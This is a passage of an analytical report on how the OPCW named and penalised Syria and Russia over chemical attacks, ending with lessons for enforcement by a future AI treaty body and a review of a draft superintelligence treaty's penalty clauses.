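However, Navalny lived in Russia and was in a Russian prison when he died, so attackers would probably have chosen to poison him there whatever had happened in 2018. The Kremlin also had other reasons to conceal the killing of a popular opponent. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the penalties from these differences between the targets. The expulsions may have discouraged attacks in Western countries, but they did not stop chemical attacks altogether.

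The 2020 penalties may also have weakened any deterrent effect of the 2018 penalties. Russia lost much of its intelligence presence in the West after Skripal was poisoned in Britain, but Navalny's poisoning in Siberia led only to sanctions on six officials and an institute.

By the time governments responded to Navalny's death, they also had fewer penalties left to threaten. Britain alone had sanctioned more than 2,900 people, organisations and ships over the war in Ukraine by December 2025. Sanctions on two more institutes and their senior staff could publicise the accusation and inconvenience the people named, but they were unlikely to change the Russian government's decisions much.

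## Did naming and suspension change Syria's conduct?

Three poisonings are too few to tell whether penalties deterred Russia. There is far more evidence on Syria: more than 300 attacks, a series of official findings and a suspension, all with known dates.

Supporters of attribution and suspension expect a government to behave better once it knows investigators will name it and other members may penalise it. Sceptics think Assad's government gave way only to military force, and that the problems force did not resolve lasted until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The Convention required Syria to stop using chemical weapons and to declare and destroy all those it had, and Syria's record on these two obligations differed.

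### Counting the attacks

*Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), published by the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, gives the most detailed count. It reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018 and accepted 336 of them. It attributed about 98 per cent of those to the government and the rest to Islamic State. At least 89 per cent involved chlorine.

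Schneider and Lütkefend graded each reported attack by the strength of its sources. To be counted, an attack needed one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones. The middle grade required two highly reliable sources or three secondary ones. The top grade required confirmation by a competent international body or three highly reliable sources. About a third of the 336 attacks fall into each grade, and Schneider and Lütkefend describe all 336 as confirmed.

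Any such count also depends on where one attack ends and the next begins. Lütkefend and Schneider (2020), in *Methodology*, suggest treating munitions that land within 1,000 metres and two hours of each other as one attack. Where they lacked details of place or time, they merged possible attacks, which keeps the total down. They gave most weight to UN and OPCW investigators, then to doctors and rescue workers on the scene, and less to journalists and human rights groups. By May 2020 they had raised the total to 349 attacks out of 519 reports.

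The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria attributed only 33 attacks to the government between 2013 and September 2018. But it investigated individual cases and did not try to count every attack, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

The institute's researchers could not visit the sites, and many of their sources worked in opposition areas. Reporting was also poor early in the war, so part of the apparent increase in attacks after 2013 may reflect better documentation. These weaknesses in the figures matter less for judging when the attacks stopped, because doctors and rescue workers in areas the opposition still held had strong reasons to report new attacks and, by 2018, years of experience doing so.

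### When the attacks stopped

The table sets the main findings and penalties beside the government attacks that followed them in the institute's 2019 list. The counts overlap.

| Date | Event | Government attacks that followed |
|---|---|---|
| August to September 2013 | Sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus; the United States threatens air strikes; Syria joins the Convention | None between 28 August and 23 December 2013; regular chlorine attacks from April 2014 |
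| August 2016 | Joint Investigative Mechanism first blames the government | 32 by the end of the year |
| 4 to 7 April 2017 | Sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun; American missile strike | 39 over the next year, none listed as sarin |
| October 2017 | Mechanism blames the government for Khan Shaykhun | 24 by 7 April 2018 |
| 7 to 14 April 2018 | Chlorine attack on Douma; American, British and French strikes | None |
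| June 2018 | Conference gives the OPCW the power to name perpetrators | None |
| April 2020 | OPCW's own team first blames the government | After the list ends |
| April 2021 | Conference suspends Syria's rights | After the list ends |

The last attack in the list was on Douma on 7 April 2018. Eighty-one days later, the Conference gave the OPCW the power to name perpetrators. It suspended Syria three years after the attack. Neither the suspension nor the reports of the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team can therefore explain why the attacks stopped.

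That team has not attributed any attack later than Douma, but the United States accused the Syrian government of another chlorine attack, in Latakia province in May 2019. If the accusation is right, the attacks did not stop completely, but they became very rare. The list has 21 attacks in the first 14 weeks of 2018.

Earlier findings had no visible effect either. The Mechanism first blamed the government in August 2016, and the government then used chlorine repeatedly in its campaign to retake Aleppo. According to the list, it used sarin again in December 2016. The Mechanism issued its finding on Khan Shaykhun in October 2017, and the next attack on the list followed within three weeks.

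Supporters of attribution can fairly reply that Assad had good reason to expect no consequences from being named, because Russia and China had vetoed sanctions based on the Mechanism's findings and Russia had then ended the Mechanism itself. The 2018 decision was different because Russia could not veto it.

The decision could also have helped to prevent new attacks, even though it came after the last one. In 2017 the government went 88 days without an attack in the list, from August to November, and then started again. The pause between Douma and the June 2018 vote was slightly shorter, so nobody could have known at the time that the campaign was over.

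### Force, territory or attribution

If the threat of force in 2013 had deterred chemical attacks in general, they should have stopped for as long as the threat was credible. They stopped for almost four months, the longest pause in the list of 336 attacks, and then resumed. About 90 per cent of the attacks took place after August 2013.

The threat did affect which chemicals the government used. Between the Ghouta attack and December 2016, the list includes only one sarin attack, in the lowest grade of confidence. The government turned to chlorine, which Schneider and Lütkefend describe as cheap, easy to obtain and less likely to make headlines because it kills fewer people. Syria had given up its declared sarin ingredients by then, so a shortage may also have limited its use of sarin.

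Schneider and Lütkefend think the United States and its allies wasted this opportunity. When the chlorine attacks began in 2014, other governments referred them to international investigators instead of taking decisive action. On this view, an investigation can do harm if governments treat it as a substitute for a response. They would have preferred a strike on Syria's helicopters, which dropped many of the chlorine bombs, or on its munitions factories.

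They credit the later strikes with restoring deterrence, citing the absence of sarin attacks after the American strike of April 2017 and of chlorine attacks after the allied strikes of April 2018. The list has another chemical attack 15 days after the 2017 strike and 38 more after that, so that strike did not end chemical warfare in Syria. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that each strike deterred the kind of attack that had provoked it.

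Even this is uncertain for sarin. The list records only 17 of the 336 attacks as sarin attacks. At that rate, a run of 39 attacks would include about two on average, so a run with none could easily be chance. The list also gives the chemical as unknown for 15 of the 39.

The evidence that strikes worked looks stronger for 2018, when attacks went from 21 in 14 weeks to none, but the government also won a major battle that week. Douma, the last opposition-held town in Eastern Ghouta, surrendered the day after the chlorine attack, before the allied strikes. Of the 39 attacks after the 2017 strike, 33 took place in Damascus or the surrounding countryside, and the government no longer had a reason to use gas there once it controlled the area.

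Schneider and Lütkefend's account of the government's strategy supports this explanation. They found that chemical attacks rose and fell with the government's military campaigns, in Hama in 2014, Idlib in 2015, Aleppo in 2016 and Eastern Ghouta in 2018. The main purpose was to punish civilians in opposition areas until they fled or gave up. During the Idlib campaign, only 3 of 58 chlorine attacks hit places the two sides were fighting over, and many fell on towns well behind the front.

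But a lack of targets can't fully explain why the attacks subsided, so something else must have restrained the government. When it launched its next big offensive, in and around Idlib in 2019 and 2020, the opposition still held towns there, and the government had used chemicals in the north-west more than a hundred times before. Yet apart from the alleged attack in Latakia, no comparable wave of chlorine attacks followed.

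By then Assad's government faced both the threat of another strike and an OPCW team with orders to name it, so the timing doesn't show which one changed its conduct. The threat of force is the more likely cause. The government had kept using chemical weapons after the Mechanism named it, but had changed its behaviour in 2013 under the threat of air strikes. A strike was also a much heavier penalty, because it could destroy aircraft, while the OPCW could take away Syria's vote.

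Still, a small deterrent could have been enough to make the government stop using chlorine, because it had plenty of other ways to terrorise civilians. In Eastern Ghouta, local rescue workers counted more than 23,000 projectiles and only 19 chlorine attacks. Survivors told Schneider and Lütkefend that the fear of gas had helped to break the town's resistance, so chlorine was useful to the government, but not essential. The prospect of being named may have helped to deter its use, but it did not stop the government from bombing civilians with ordinary explosives.

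### What Syria went on hiding

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 to ward off American air strikes, according to AP. This is the clearest case of outside pressure changing Assad's conduct. His government declared chemical weapons it had never publicly admitted to having, let inspectors in and gave up all the chemicals it had declared. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026) records that the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

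The threat of force achieved this together with the treaty, which gave Syria a way to avoid air strikes and gave inspectors a legal right to check what it had handed over. It would have been hard to remove chemical stocks safely with air strikes, and the United States had no inspectors on the ground to account for them.

But the declaration was incomplete. It listed 26 sites, and about 100 more are suspected. Some of those may turn out to have had nothing to do with chemical weapons, so their number doesn't show how many weapons Syria hid. Even the declared total depends on whether sites or facilities are counted. Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern affairs, counts 41 facilities at 23 sites.

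The suspension had no visible effect on this concealment. When Assad's government fell more than three and a half years later, Syria had completed none of the three tasks that would have restored its rights.

The prospect of regaining Syria's vote at the OPCW gave Assad little reason to admit to any chemical weapons he still had. The OPCW's own findings had made an honest declaration even riskier, because by 2021 any sarin bombs he declared would have matched evidence from attacks that the organisation had blamed on his air force.

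### What inspectors found after Assad fell

By May 2026, OPCW teams had visited more than 20 locations with the new government's help and taken 19 samples. They found traces of two chemical warfare agents in buried, deteriorating barrels, and learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had gone missing from a site near Aleppo. The Syrian army is investigating their disappearance.

The main discovery came in early May 2026, at several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. According to Al-Bab (2026), Syrian officials told Reuters that the teams had found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, an additive that Assad's forces used in making sarin. UN Geneva (2026) reports that some of the rockets were the same type as those fired at Ghouta in 2013.

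Director-General Fernando Arias said the finds confirmed the OPCW's view that Assad's government had withheld information, the Swiss news agency AWP reported in *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*. Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, goes further and calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. That is hard to dispute, since a government is unlikely to overlook a set of sites with bombs, chemicals and mixing equipment.

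Britain's delegate told the Security Council that the discovery "demonstrates unequivocally" that Assad had lied in claiming to have no active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. Assad's claim was false, but the sarin attacks of 2017 are better proof of that than the hidden weapons, which Syria could have made before 2013 and kept.

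The discovery may also help explain why the sarin attacks ended in 2017. If the government still had usable ingredients and additives, and suitable bombs, it probably stopped by choice, which makes deterrence a likelier explanation than a lack of supplies. The laboratory analysis may settle whether the chemicals were still usable at the time.

Russia has blamed the OPCW for the long dispute. In June 2026 its delegate questioned how quickly the organisation seemed to be assigning blame for the new finds, according to UN News' *Syria*. In September he told the Security Council that the Secretariat had artificially dragged out the Syrian case for more than ten years to keep up pressure on the country. But the inspectors had refused to certify Syria's declaration because they suspected, correctly, it was incomplete.

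In June 2026, the new government amended the declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time since 2014 that they had verified the destruction of chemical munitions from Syria.

These bombs belonged to a category that, according to ThePrint, covers unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemicals. Syria has therefore begun with the easier part of the work and still has to deal with the chemicals. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, also told the Conference in November 2026 that a team had just identified more equipment, probably linked to making or using chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. By then Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages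 of documents.

The suspension may have encouraged Assad's successors to cooperate. They wanted Syria's vote back, and they amended the declaration about three weeks before the Council restored the vote. But they also wanted better relations with the West. The day before the Council's decision, President Trump said he would take Syria off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Removal from the list was worth much more to Syria than a vote at the OPCW, because the list carries restrictions on aid and trade.

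Syria's behaviour since July 2026 also suggests that regaining its rights was not its main motive for cooperating. It could have slowed down once it had them back, but it destroyed the 42 bombs in the following month and continued to help inspectors search through the autumn. The new rulers had not built the weapons, and many Syrians had suffered from them, so the government had its own reasons to get rid of them.

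The OPCW could not make Assad reveal what he was hiding, but its persistence was still valuable. Had it accepted the original declaration in 2014, the new government might have inherited a closed case, with no list of suspected sites and no inspectors already familiar with the programme. Because the OPCW kept a record of what was missing, inspectors could act on it as soon as a government let them in.

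### Criminal cases

An official finding may also expose the people who ordered or carried out an attack to prosecution, because the OPCW's evidence goes to the UN mechanism that prepares case files for prosecutors. Prison is a greater threat to commanders than the loss of OPCW voting rights is to their government.

While Assad was in power, few of those responsible for chemical attacks had to worry about prosecution. In November 2023 French judges issued arrest warrants for him, his brother Maher and two officers over the sarin attacks of August 2013. France's highest court annulled Assad's warrant in July 2025 because he was still president when the judges issued it. The case did not depend on the OPCW's power to attribute attacks, since those attacks took place before the organisation began investigating in Syria under its own mandate.

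The prospects for prosecution improved after Assad fell. In May 2026 the new authorities announced that they had arrested 18 people with alleged links to the chemical weapons programme, including senior officers, former experts and members of the security services, AWP reported. In September Syria's ambassador told the Security Council that Syria was preparing its first court hearing over the use of chemical weapons. The United States asked other governments to help Syria bring those responsible to justice.

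Prosecutors could use the OPCW's work in such a trial, especially the names in its confidential annexes. But a conviction requires stronger proof than the team's findings did, so a court would have to test the evidence again and connect it to each defendant. The newly recovered documents may help with that if they record who gave the orders.

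## Can the organisation penalise a powerful member?

Only 15 states voted against suspending Syria in 2021. Russia has more supporters than that, as well as a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Ukraine, Britain and their allies still want the OPCW to hold Russia accountable. In theory it could, because no OPCW member has a veto.

The procedure may only work against a weak and isolated government. It needs an official finding on who is responsible, 28 votes in the Council and two-thirds of the votes cast in the Conference. A powerful state can make all three hard to get. The organisation also needs money, and the United States is supposed to provide about a fifth of it.

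The OPCW has not started this procedure against Russia. What Russia has lost is its seat on the Council.

### Russia's election defeats

The Conference fills two or three of Eastern Europe's five Council seats each year. In 2023 Russia won 65 votes, one short of what it needed, and Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine took the seats, TASS reported. Russia lost again in 2024. In 2025 it won 51 votes, while Slovenia won 122, Slovakia 107 and Ukraine 99, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. On 24 November 2026 Russia fell to 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia.

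Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, treats these defeats as a judgement on the use of chemical weapons. After the latest vote, he said that a state that uses banned chemicals as a weapon "cannot oversee" the ban, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Some governments probably did vote against Russia for that reason, and its support fell over the same years in which the OPCW kept finding tear gas on the Ukrainian battlefield. But governments don't have to explain their votes, and others may have been punishing the invasion itself or may have seen no point in backing a candidate that kept losing.

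Unlike a suspension, an election defeat doesn't require anyone to establish that Russia broke the treaty, or the Council to make a request or set a deadline. Russia remains a member, as reported in UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*, and it still votes in the Conference. It can stand again every year. Syria had to complete a list of tasks before it could regain its rights, whereas Russia only needs enough votes, so it could return to the Council without changing its conduct.

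The loss still has a practical effect. A Council member friendly to the accused helps to block a decision even by abstaining. Replacing Russia with Poland or Estonia would replace a certain opponent of any action against Russia with a likely supporter. A single seat can matter, since the request to Syria in July 2020 passed with only one vote to spare. But one seat wouldn't be enough by itself. Even if all 15 members from Eastern Europe and from Western Europe and associated states supported a request to Russia, its sponsors would need 13 more votes from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

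### Russia's objections to the elections

Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained after the 2026 vote that countries with the same military and political interests would hold more than a third of the Council, according to TASS. That means at least 14 of the 41 seats, which is enough to block any decision on substance. NATO and EU members could therefore protect one another from a request under Article XII, but they would need 28 votes, twice as many, to act against Russia.

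He also blamed "bloc discipline" for the result. The EU and NATO together have 36 members, so discipline within those two groups explains only part of Poland's 117 votes.

Tarabrin also complained that the voting formula forced Russia and its supporters to vote for their direct rivals. Presumably each country had to name as many candidates as there were seats, so a country voting for Russia also had to vote for Poland or Estonia. The rule may be unfair, but it didn't decide the 2026 election. At most 46 of Estonia's 111 votes came from Russia's 46 supporters, so without them Estonia would still have had at least 65 votes to Russia's 46.

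His deputy, Azar Dzhioev, accused EU and NATO members of interfering in the regional group's choice of representatives, and warned that any member could now demand a vote to reject a regional nominee it disliked, TASS reported. The Convention gives him some support. Under Article VIII, the countries of each region designate their own members, and one of Eastern Europe's five should, as a rule, be the country with the region's most significant chemical industry, which Russia can plausibly claim to be.

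But the region had not settled the matter itself. Three countries were competing for two seats, so somebody had to choose among them. Many Eastern European countries also belong to the EU or NATO, and they have as much right as Russia to help choose who represents the region.

Dzhioev's warning is more persuasive when applied to the rest of the world. If a majority can keep an unpopular state off the Council year after year, it can penalise that state without an investigation or a chance to answer a charge. Ukraine's foreign ministry openly wants to use the elections to keep Russia isolated within the organisation. Ukraine also has a seat on the Council until 2028, so it could vote on any request to Russia that the Council considers before then, even though it is the accuser, and Russia probably couldn't. A formal suspension would at least require the members to say what Russia had done.

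### What inspectors confirmed in Ukraine

The current test is the war in Ukraine, where each side accuses the other of using chemical weapons. Most of the evidence concerns CS, a tear gas that irritates the eyes, skin and lungs. The Convention lets police use riot control agents such as CS but bans them as a method of warfare. Ukraine says that Russian forces use the gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of buildings and trenches into the open, where they are easier to attack (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*).

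Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical assistance visits. The Arms Control Association reports that Ukraine gave the inspectors a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench after an alleged attack near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September 2024. OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories independently found CS in the grenade and in soil from a dark splatter beside it.

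The second report, in February 2025, covered three alleged incidents near Illinka and the village of Mariivka in October 2024. OPCW (2025) records CS, related compounds or their breakdown products in all the grenades collected, and in soil and vegetation from the same places. The report on a third visit, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), followed in June. This time the laboratories also found traces on parts of a drone.

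None of the three reports identified who had used the chemical. The OPCW stressed that it had not tried to establish the chemical's source in the first report, according to Ukrainska Pravda (2024), and the second blamed neither side, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Supporters of Ukraine sometimes treat the reports as proof that Russia used the chemical. Euromaidan Press' *“Lilac” CS gas, outlawed since 1925, is now Russia’s silent weapon*, for example, called the third report another confirmed instance of Russia using chemical weapons, but the laboratories had confirmed only the chemical's presence.

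The distinction matters more for CS than for the sarin used in Syria. Investigators could match that sarin to the Syrian stockpile, but police forces all over the world stock CS, so finding it in a trench is consistent with either a Russian attack or someone planting a grenade there.

Russia makes roughly this argument. According to TASS, it objected that the samples for the third report came only from the Ukrainian side. The inspectors checked how Ukraine had handled the samples, but this check only covers what happened after somebody picked up the grenade. An investigator needs other evidence to show how the grenade got into the trench.

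### What Ukraine's investigation claims

Ukraine tried to supply that evidence in a 79-page report on the Illinka attack. The Secretariat circulated the report to all members at Ukraine's request on 17 November 2026. The report says that Russian soldiers violated the Convention by using CS in the attack, according to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*.

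The investigators concluded that a Mavic 3, a small commercial drone, dropped a Russian RG-Vo grenade on a border guards' observation post, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). They traced this type of grenade from a state-owned Russian factory to a military arsenal and then to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. They also found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows the grenade falling on the Ukrainian troops.

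The supply chain shows who made the grenade but can't prove who dropped it, because armies capture each other's weapons. Both armies also fly commercial drones of this kind. The video is therefore especially important, because it would connect the munition to an attack that someone on the Russian side filmed.

Tarabrin attacked this point, claiming that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). If the channel no longer exists, outsiders will find it harder to check when the video appeared and who posted it.

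The Secretariat reviewed how the Ukrainians had collected samples, examined digital evidence and tracked who handled it, and found that their procedures met its own standards. This makes careless handling or a crude fake less likely. But the Secretariat did not endorse the conclusion about Russia, and an investigation by a country at war with the accused will not satisfy everyone, even if it is done well.

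Ukrainian prosecutors went further than the report and, on 19 November, formally named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect. They accuse him of ordering attacks in which Russian troops dropped at least seven chemical grenades on border guards in the same region between September 2024 and January 2025. Ukraine is unlikely to be able to try him unless it captures him, and no court has tested the evidence.

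The report also covers only one attack. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russia using munitions with riot control agents or other hazardous chemicals, up from the roughly 12,500 that LB.ua reported in March 2026. Ukraine told the Council that 2,862 of its soldiers had sought medical care for symptoms of exposure by October 2025. The OPCW's laboratories have confirmed CS in samples from five alleged incidents. The total of more than 14,000 is plausible for a tactic that Ukraine describes as routine, but nobody outside Ukraine has verified it.

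### Russia's denial and counter-accusations

At the November 2026 Conference, Tarabrin called the accusations "absolutely groundless and unsubstantiated", according to TASS. He said that Russia regularly submits evidence of Ukraine using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent. Russia alleges, for example, that Ukrainian forces fired munitions containing chloropicrin in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April 2026, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. Ukraine, in turn, accuses Russia of using chloropicrin.

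Russia deserves an answer to these claims, and in July 2025 it asked the OPCW for a technical mission, as Ukraine had done. But nearly every OPCW member regards occupied Donetsk as Ukrainian, and inspectors who went there at Russia's request might seem to accept its claim to the territory.

Vesti reported in September 2026 that Tarabrin had also questioned the honesty of the experts who took samples in Ukraine, and had noted that the Secretariat still hadn't named a culprit. We can infer little from this, because nobody has given the Secretariat the job of naming one. Russia itself argues that the OPCW has no right to name culprits.

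### Whether the OPCW could name the user

Paragraph 20 of the 2018 decision allows expert help for a member's own investigation, and Ukraine seems to have received it. Ukraine (2026) told the Council in March that the Secretariat was supporting its national investigation "within the framework of relevant decisions" of the Conference.

The paragraph arguably also lets the Director-General name a perpetrator in her own report if Ukraine asks her to, because it allows her to provide expertise to identify one. But the text describes help for a member's investigation and does not mention a separate finding by the OPCW. If she relied on the broader reading against Russia, she would invite a legal dispute, and her mandate would be weaker than the one for Syria, which India and others already consider unlawful.

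Ukraine evidently considers the existing arrangements inadequate. In July 2025 it asked the Director-General to take steps towards an independent mechanism that would examine the alleged attacks and identify the perpetrators, organisers and sponsors. It relied on paragraph 19, in which the Conference praised independent investigations as a step towards "universal attribution" but did not instruct the Director-General to create such a mechanism (Ukraine, 2025). In November 2026 Sybiha was still calling on the OPCW and its members to set up "an effective attribution mechanism", Anews reported.

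At the Conference that month, Britain similarly called "independent OPCW identification of those responsible" the necessary next step, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the EU said the next steps had to include identifying the perpetrators "through the mechanisms of the OPCW", according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. By 26 November, the day before the session was due to end, news reports had not mentioned any decision by the Conference to order such an identification.

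Ukraine can also request a formal investigation of alleged use under the Convention's annex on verification, which needs no new mandate. The OPCW said in May 2024 that it was open to such requests, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations*, but Ukraine has relied on technical assistance visits instead. After a formal investigation, the OPCW could give its own account of where the grenades came from, though it might still not say who dropped them.

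Supporters of a mandate like the Syrian one would probably have to win another vote in the Conference, and the 2026 election gives a rough idea of their chances. If all 46 states that voted for Russia opposed a draft, it would need 92 votes to pass, more than either the 2018 decision or Syria's suspension received. The opposition might well be smaller, because some of those 46 would probably abstain, as dozens of states did over Syria. The 117 states that voted for Poland were willing to disappoint Russia in an election, but ordering an investigation of a permanent member of the Security Council is a bigger step.

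China would probably object to any vote. At the November 2025 Conference, a senior Chinese diplomat, Wang Daxue, complained that members increasingly called votes instead of talking to one another, according to China Daily (2025). But consensus on attribution in Ukraine would require Russia's agreement, so supporters have to choose between a vote and no decision.

Suspending Russia would be even harder than naming it, because the sponsors would also have to win over the OPCW's Executive Council. Russia would presumably veto any sanctions at the UN Security Council. An official finding might still help persuade governments outside the Western alliances to impose their own penalties. But more than two years after the Illinka attack, the members have not begun the process they used with Syria.

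### The missing money

Russia's opponents also need the OPCW to be able to afford an investigation. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November 2026 that the organisation was in a "precarious situation", with a quarter of its €83 million annual budget missing. Members still owed about €20 million in dues for the year, and the OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve.

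In an email to staff, Dallafior said the largest payer had not paid in full. She did not name the United States, but two other sources confirmed it was behind with its dues. Gregory Koblentz, an expert on chemical and biological weapons at George Mason University, said that by October it had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. If it had paid nothing more by late November, it owed about €13.6 million, roughly two-thirds of the shortfall, and other members owed the rest.

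TASS reported that Dallafior told all divisions of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December while they reviewed their plans for 2027. The pause includes deployments to Syria, where inspectors are still dealing with the weapons that Assad hid. She warned that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January if the arrears did not arrive very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*.

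Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that losing American support could endanger efforts to stop chemical weapons use around the world. The most immediate harm to investigations is delay. Inspectors cannot visit a site, interview witnesses or send samples to laboratories without money for travel, security and analysis. Chemical traces decay in the meantime, and the laboratories that examined the Ukrainian samples were already looking for breakdown products as well as CS itself. Investigations of new allegations, such as the reports of chemical attacks in Sudan, might also have to wait. Ukraine can continue its own investigation, but Russia finds evidence gathered by Ukraine easiest to dismiss.

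Voluntary donations can fill only part of the gap. In November, Britain gave another £350,000 for the work in Syria, and it says it was the largest voluntary contributor from 2024 to 2026. Donors usually reserve this money for particular projects, so it doesn't cover the general budget. Using it to pay for attribution in Ukraine would also revive the complaint that accusers fund the investigators.

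The members still support the organisation's work. The Council unanimously supported a revised budget for 2027, which restores routine inspections of the chemical industry to 241. But approving a budget doesn't oblige anyone to pay on time, and the Convention's penalty for debt takes effect slowly. The United States would lose its vote only when it owed two years' dues, or about €34 million. If it paid nothing more for 2026 and nothing in 2027, it would owe about €30.6 million at the end of 2027, assuming its dues stayed the same and it had no older debts. It would therefore keep its vote until some time in 2028, whereas the OPCW used up its reserve within the first year.

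There is no evidence that the United States is withholding money to stop an investigation, and it has long supported attribution. But a rich member that wanted to stop an investigation could withhold its money without needing a veto or any allies, and the shortfall would affect inspectors long before the member lost its vote.

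## Could an AI treaty body impose costs itself?

The OPCW has never formally penalised a powerful member. An AI treaty body would have to be ready to penalise one from the start, because most companies training the most advanced AI systems are in the United States or China.

### What exists in late 2026

No AI treaty body exists yet. AP reported that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty under it.

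The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council called them an "AI" dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

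Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails". In the vaguer Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for better communication about AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither government has announced inspections or penalties.

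On 21 September, 22 leaders called on UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, make checks possible and convene governments once AI systems reached certain levels of capability, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Türkiye proposed a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW when it gained the power to name perpetrators, has joined the campaign. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI,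 according to El Cronista's *UN*.

### What the proposals say about violations

Researchers have focused more on catching violators than on penalising them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deliberately leaves out enforcement. The most detailed clauses on penalties come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans).

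*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the institute. The treaty would ban any new training run (the process that creates an AI model) of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

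A Technical Body would do the work that the Secretariat does at the OPCW. Above it would sit an Executive Council, at first with only two members, the United States and China. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then found a violation, it could take four measures:

- "require additional monitoring or restrictions on AI activities";
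- "require relinquishment of AI hardware";
- "call for sanctions";
- recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes.

The Technical Body could carry out the extra monitoring itself, but the violator would have to hand over its own hardware, and governments would have to impose the sanctions or take the protective actions. As at the OPCW, the most severe penalties would depend on someone outside the organisation.

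The voting rule is a bigger obstacle. Under the draft, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", with no exception for a member accused of a violation. The United States and China could together order a third country to give up its chips, but either could block a finding against itself. In the chemical weapons treaty body, Syria could vote against its own suspension but could not block it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) identifies the same flaw in nuclear agreements, where countries with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies, and recommends designing AI institutions to prevent it.

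The draft by Scher and colleagues borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention but has weaker rules for inspecting suspected sites. These inspections would need consensus too, and the inspected country would have to approve the inspectors. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it.

They also say that under the Convention, their model, the OPCW's Executive Council has the power to recommend sanctions, but that power belongs to the Conference. This matters because the Conference includes every member, whereas their coalition has no assembly where other countries could outvote the United States or China.

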